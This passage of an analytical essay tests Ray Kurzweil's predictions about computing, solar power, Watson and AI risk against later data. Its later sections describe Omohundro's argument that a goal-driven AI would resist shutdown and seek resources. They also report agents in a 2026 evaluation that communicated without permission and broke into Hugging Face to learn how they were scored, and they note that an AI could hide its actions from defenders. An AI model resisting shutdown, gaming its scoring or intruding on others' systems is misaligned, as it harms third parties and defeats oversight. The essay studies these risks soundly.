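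10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second

That equals Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together, 10^10 people at 10^16 calculations per second each. He thought this was still too small a change to count as the Singularity. He expected human life to be transformed by the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so that each year's new computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains.

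AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billionfold gain. Doubling humanity's total thinking power every year, as projected for the early 2030s, might already be profoundly disruptive. A billionfold gain makes more sense as an upper limit, by which point something dramatic should have happened.

Kurzweil's forecast also requires computing to improve faster than it ever has for long. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, and he allowed roughly fifteen years for them, or one every six months. At 49 percent a year, a billionfold gain takes about 52 years, which would move the date from the mid-2040s to the 2080s even if computing reached 10^17 on time.

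In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the date of 2045 but now describes the goal as people connecting their brains to computers in the cloud and expanding their intelligence millions of times. If all 10^10 people expanded theirs a millionfold, the total amount of computing would still be a thousand times smaller than in the 2005 calculation.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the link between capability and transformation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A machine could still pass Kurzweil's test in 2029, but their argument makes his forecast for 2045 much less certain, because hospitals, regulators and billions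 of individuals would all have to accept a connection between brains and computers within sixteen years.

The economist John Quiggin makes a broader complaint in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), where he reposted his 2005 review with the remark that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. This is unfair to Kurzweil in particular, because he still gives 2029 and 2045, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian report from September 2026. His date for human-level AI, 2029, was 24 years away when he spoke to Rose and is now three years away.

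### How his earlier predictions have scored

Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that his predictions usually turn out to be too pessimistic. The best test of that claim is his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which has separate chapters of predictions for 2009 and 2019.

Kurzweil graded his 147 predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, a figure that Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* and many other articles repeat. "Essentially correct" includes predictions that came true a year or two late.

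Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine volunteers do the grading for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and gave them the list in random order. They made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false, and these divided roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong thought this was a good result for ten-year forecasts.

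Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020), 34 volunteers made more than 3,000 judgements of 105 statements. More than half of the judgements were "false", the lowest grade.

Much of the gap between 86 percent and about half comes from vague wording. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this as correct, partly because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and on their belts. A reader who takes "embedded" to mean built into the fabric would mark it wrong. Another prediction, "cables are disappearing", includes no number, so it could be marked correct in almost any year.

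The volunteers had no stake in Kurzweil's reputation, so their scores are more trustworthy than his own. But they were a small, self-selected group and sometimes disagreed with one another. Both methods also weight every prediction equally, so a safe one about lighter laptops counts as much as a bold one about machine intelligence.

Several of the clearest failed predictions were about people's habits. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009 and keyboards to be rare by 2019. Speech recognition became good enough for much of this, but people kept typing. In the 2005 talk he predicted that computers would start to disappear into clothing by 2010, with displays that projected images onto the retina, but people continued to carry phones in their pockets. He also demonstrated a telephone that translated speech, and said every mobile phone would do this by the following decade.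 Translation arrived on phones roughly on time.

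## March 2011: solar power, Watson and the dangers of AI

Kurzweil's third interview with Rose promoted *Transcendent Man*, a film about his life and ideas. He appeared with its director, Barry Ptolemy, in the episode of 18 March 2011, after a discussion of Libya. Godinez (2011), in *Futurist Ray Kurzweil being interviewed on Charlie Rose on PBS tonight*, had told readers in Dallas that the interview would air on the night of 3 March, two weeks before it did. The film had just gone on sale after a run of individual screenings.

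Ptolemy read *The Singularity Is Near* in 2006 and then followed Kurzweil around the world as he presented its arguments. According to the website of *Transcendent Man*, the cast includes Colin Powell, Stevie Wonder and William Shatner, along with two prominent critics, the Stanford neuroscience professor William Hurlbut and the computer scientist Hugo de Garis. David Cowan, an investor who reviewed the film for MIT Technology Review, says much of it is about Kurzweil's father, whose writings Kurzweil has preserved in the hope of one day restoring him, at least as an AI replica. Cowan thought the critics discredited themselves on screen, but he was hardly neutral, since Kurzweil's son had invited him to the screening.

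The fullest text of Rose questioning Kurzweil is the BusinessWeek column of 3 March. Talking Biz News reported that Bloomberg promoted the column "almost as an extension" of the nightly show. It came out on the day Dallas expected the broadcast, and a note in the text describes Kurzweil holding up a smartphone, so the two men probably spoke in person. The column may be an edited extract from the television recording. But no source confirms this, Ptolemy does not appear in the column, and neither man mentions the film.

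In the column, Kurzweil told Rose that people were already merging with machines, citing cochlear implants and devices in the brains of Parkinson's patients. He said that his phone did the work of a computer that had filled a building when he was a student, and that one day it would be the size of a blood cell. A 2011 phone had a volume of about 60 cubic centimetres, which would have to be halved about 39 times to reach that size. Phones have grown since then because people wanted bigger screens. Their chips have kept improving, but a working computer the size of a blood cell would also need power and a way to communicate, and Kurzweil did not discuss either with Rose.

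### Solar power

Kurzweil said that solar output had doubled every two years for twenty years and was eight doublings from meeting all of the world's energy needs. Eight doublings are a 256-fold increase, which implies that solar then met about 0.4 percent of those needs. At two years per doubling, it would reach 100 percent in sixteen years, in 2027. PV Tech's *Could Kurzweil be right about solar, the Google of energy?* gives the same date.

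Kurzweil's starting share was wrong. The oil company BP put world solar output in 2011 at 55.7 terawatt-hours (TWh), a figure that Resilience's *Renewable energy* (2012) reproduces. That was about 0.1 percent of the world's energy, even if solar output is measured by the fuel that power stations would have burned to produce the same electricity. It was about 0.25 percent of the world's electricity, so his figure would have been closer if he had meant electricity alone.

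Growth was also slower than he forecast. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), solar produced 256 TWh in 2015 and 2,778 TWh in 2025. Output grew about 50-fold from 2011 to 2025, averaging one doubling every two and a half years. It kept up with Kurzweil's rate until 2015, doubling about every 1.8 years, but each doubling since then has taken nearly three years.

| | Kurzweil's forecast | Actual |
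|---|---|---|
| Share of world energy, 2011 | 0.4% | About 0.1% |
| Average doubling time, 2011 to 2025 | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| Growth in output, 2011 to 2025 | 128-fold | 50-fold |
| Share of world energy, 2025 | 50% | 1.7%, or about 4% by the older method |

The two figures for 2025 use different counting methods. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts solar at 8.7 percent of electricity and the total energy supply at just over 600 exajoules. Solar's 2,778 TWh is 10 exajoules, or about 1.7 percent of that total. But this compares the electricity from a solar panel with the fuel that goes into an engine or a power station. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, point out that about two-thirds of that primary energy never does useful work, so the comparison understates solar. Until 2024 the review counted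 solar as the amount of fuel it replaced, which gives a share of about 4 percent.

Even by the more generous method, solar's share in 2025 was about a twelfth of what the forecast required. The error in Kurzweil's starting figure contributed more to the shortfall than the slower growth did. Solar began with about a quarter of the share he assumed, then grew by less than half as much as he expected, while the world's total energy use rose by about a quarter.

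Solar Power World (2016) reported that he repeated the forecast in 2016, telling an audience that solar panels produced 2 percent of the world's energy, "right on schedule", and would reach 100 percent in twelve years. At the time, solar supplied only about 1 percent of the world's electricity. It still supplied less than 2 percent of total energy in 2025, by the Energy Institute's current method.

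The forecast also stretches the law of accelerating returns, which concerns how much a fixed sum of money buys, to cover how many solar panels people install. Installation depends on factories, land, power lines and government policy as well as price. Kurzweil told Rose that output kept doubling "regardless of all the political debates". Yet Resilience attributed the boom largely to generous incentives in Europe, which had 74 percent of the world's solar capacity in 2011. The purchases these incentives encouraged gave manufacturers a reason to expand and cut costs, so politics helped to produce the doubling.

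Econlib (2008) argued that solar use was unlikely to keep doubling every two years for twenty years, because it would grow more slowly if nobody found an efficient solution that could scale, and should grow faster if somebody did. The doubling slowed after 2015, but growth stayed exponential. Solar met three-quarters of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, according to Ember. If its output doubled every three years, by about 2036 it would produce as much electricity as the whole world uses now.

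That pace may not last, because people need much of their power when the sun is not shining. Ember estimates that the batteries installed in 2025 could move 14 percent of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. Battery costs fell 45 percent that year, so storage could improve quickly.

There is more than enough sunlight to meet people's energy needs. When the Israeli prime minister asked whether there was enough, Kurzweil answered that there was 10,000 times more than people needed. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use 600 exajoules of energy a year, an average of 19 terawatts, so the ratio is about 9,000. Panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so people would need to collect about five parts in 10,000 of the sunlight instead of the one part he mentioned.

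### Deep Blue and Watson

Kurzweil defined artificial intelligence for Rose as machines performing functions that used to require human intelligence, and said the list of such tasks was getting "broader and broader". His first example was chess. He had predicted in the early 1980s that a computer would take the world championship by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Cowan's review instead dates the prediction to the 1970s and gives the predicted year as 1995.

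After Kasparov lost, people said that chess was not a very creative game. Kurzweil conceded that they had a point, since a logical machine ought to be good at chess. But people also said that computers would never master the subtleties of language, such as puns and metaphors. In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show whose clues are full of wordplay. Kurzweil told Greenberg (2011), in *Back to the futurist*, that Watson was "harder to dismiss" and that AI was "very much on schedule".

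Greenberg reminded Kurzweil that he had also predicted a computer capable of 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2009. Kurzweil replied that IBM's Sequoia would reach that speed in 2011, so he was only slightly behind. Sequoia was ranked the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2012, with about 16 petaflops on the standard test and a theoretical peak of 20.

Kurzweil was right that language would not remain exclusive to humans. Judges in the Finnish experiment described earlier could not reliably tell a language model from a person, even in long conversations. But Watson was weak evidence that this would happen soon. It searched a large store of documents for possible answers, scored each one with many separate programs, and pressed the buzzer if its confidence score was high enough. In one final round, on US cities, it answered "Toronto". IBM later tried to adapt Watson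 to advise cancer doctors, and sold much of its health business in 2022 after disappointing results.

People who dismissed Deep Blue had some reason to change their test for machine intelligence. Many had thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat a grandmaster. Deep Blue did it by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else, so they learned that chess was a poor test. It is much harder to dismiss a current language model on these grounds, because the same system can discuss a poem, write a program and solve a mathematical problem.

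### What Kurzweil told people who fear AI

Rose asked Kurzweil what he said to people who fear AI. Kurzweil replied that there was a movement, based on his own writings, to ban such technologies, but he didn't think a ban would work. He said ethical standards could help keep the technology safe, as could rapid-response systems like those that deal with software viruses. This defence was "far from perfect", he said, but nobody had taken the internet down "for even a second". He called technology a double-edged sword, like fire, which kept people warm and served as a weapon.

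He also rejected science fiction's idea of evil machines. Machines had made many people more capable, he said, and conflicts were still between groups of people who all had machines. Three days after the broadcast, he told WBUR, a Boston radio station, that the exponential rise of these technologies was "inexorable", but "how we apply it is not".

Kurzweil had been much grimmer in *The Singularity Is Near*. Its chapter on dangers covers engineered viruses and self-replicating nanobots that could consume living things. It also grants that there can be no absolute protection against a hostile AI, because a more intelligent machine could find its way around safeguards that people had designed. Rose's magazine column included none of this. A short answer has to leave things out, but readers of the column would think that the defences against computer viruses were a good model for AI, without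 knowing that Kurzweil himself doubted that any technical defence would be enough.

He could be more direct in conversation. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *An Oral History Interview with Ray Kurzweil, Part 3 of 4*, recorded in November 2004, he pointed out that technology had made it possible to kill a hundred million people in two world wars. He said a terrorist could use the laboratory methods that might cure cancer to design a destructive virus. He wanted governments to spend tens of billions of dollars on defences against biological viruses, and he did not expect a utopia. But he thought technology had helped people far more than it had hurt them, and that few would want to return to the life of two hundred years ago, when life expectancy was 37.

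### Joy's case for giving some technologies up

The movement that Kurzweil mentioned to Rose owed much to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 and an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. A small group might build a pathogen with knowledge and ordinary equipment, without the rare materials and large facilities that a nuclear weapon requires. Pathogens and self-replicating robots can also make more of themselves, so the harm from one accident or malicious act could spread across the world. Joy concluded that people should relinquish the most dangerous technologies and limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision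 to give up biological weapons, and the treaty that followed, as evidence that this could be done.

Kurzweil's main reply was that the good and dangerous technologies are the same, so researchers cannot keep the knowledge that would cure cancer and give up the knowledge that would help a bioterrorist. He also argued in the 2005 book that a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground, where responsible scientists could not develop defences.

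The history of biological weapons gives each man some support. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, so a ban without inspection did not stop a determined state. But most other countries did not build one, and the world would have been more dangerous if dozens had.

Kurzweil and Joy also agreed more than Kurzweil's answer to Rose suggests. In his book, Kurzweil accepts narrow limits, such as a ban on nanorobots that can replicate in the natural environment. In October 2005, two weeks before his second interview with Rose, he and Joy published *Recipe for Destruction* in the New York Times. They objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome because they considered it too dangerous to release. So Kurzweil was willing to restrict specific knowledge when he thought it was close enough to a weapon.

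In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it, so Kurzweil's claim that a ban would fail is untested. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the bill would reach systems already in use. If that is correct, it supports Kurzweil's point that dangerous technology is hard to separate from useful technology.

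A ban on advanced AI would in one respect be easier to enforce than a ban on pathogens, because training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find. This advantage will shrink as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Kurzweil raised a different problem in 2023, when he declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4. He considered the criterion too vague and warned that those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind companies or countries that did not.

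### Machines with aims that nobody intended

Kurzweil's answer to Rose leaves out the possibility that an AI could cause harm even if neither it nor anyone giving it orders is malicious. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) illustrates this with a chess-playing robot. If its only goal is to win games, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not win then, and to acquire more computing power, which would help it win. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, unless the designers build in something to counteract it.

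The robot in Omohundro's example needs only a goal and the ability to plan, so this argument does not require a conscious machine. The website of *Transcendent Man* presents the critics' fear as a loss of control once machines become conscious, which makes the fear easier to dismiss as science fiction.

In 2005 Kurzweil said that AI would reflect human values because it would be built into people's bodies and brains. His own timetable weakens this argument, because he forecasts human-level AI for 2029 but does not expect people to connect their brains to computers until the 2030s. For at least a few years, machines as capable as people would be separate from them.

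In *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for TIME, Kurzweil (2014) gave another reason for confidence, which was that AI was in the hands of a billion or more people, not one or two. He also pointed to the safety guidelines that biologists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Wide distribution makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI, but it offers less protection against a flaw in the AI itself, because millions of users may rely on copies of the same model.

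Kurzweil addresses the objection in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He distinguishes deliberate misuse from cases where programmers give an AI the wrong goal, and from cases where it learns harmful ways of reaching the right one. He is cautiously optimistic about technical research on these problems. He told Zoë Corbyn of the Guardian, in *AI scientist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that the major companies were putting more effort into safety than into new advances, but he gave no figures to support this.

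An incident in July 2026 fits Omohundro's argument better than Kurzweil's answer to Rose. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

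No group of people had sent the agents to attack another group, and METR did not find that the agents wanted to hurt anybody. They apparently treated information about the scoring as useful and broke into another organisation's systems to get it. This was one incident in a test of hacking skills, so it is weak evidence of how often agents will do such things in ordinary work. But it shows that Kurzweil's choice between evil machines and human conflict was incomplete.

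### Rapid response and resilience

Defences against software viruses work because somebody notices an early infection, works out how to recognise the virus, and sends an update to other computers before it reaches them. The first victims are harmed, but the wider system survives. To protect people from AI in the same way, defenders would need early failures that were visible and small enough to survive. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", the kind of early failure this strategy depends on. If an AI could hide what it was doing, there might be no such warning.

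Rapid response also has risks, because a company that can send a repair to millions of computers within minutes can send a mistake just as fast. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The internet stayed up, as Kurzweil would have expected, but hospitals and airlines lost the use of their machines.

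Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks, and they urge institutional reform. Their approach resembles Kurzweil's rapid response and, even more closely, his 2004 proposal to spend heavily on defences before an attack. They and Kurzweil all assume that some dangerous technology will exist, and they try to limit the damage.

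Kapoor and his co-authors expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, which would give institutions time to adapt. Kurzweil expects progress to keep accelerating, so each new danger would leave less time to respond than the last. Defenders would have faster tools too, and AI might design a vaccine or find a software flaw in hours. But people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade others to take it, and Kurzweil has not shown that those steps are speeding up nearly as fast.
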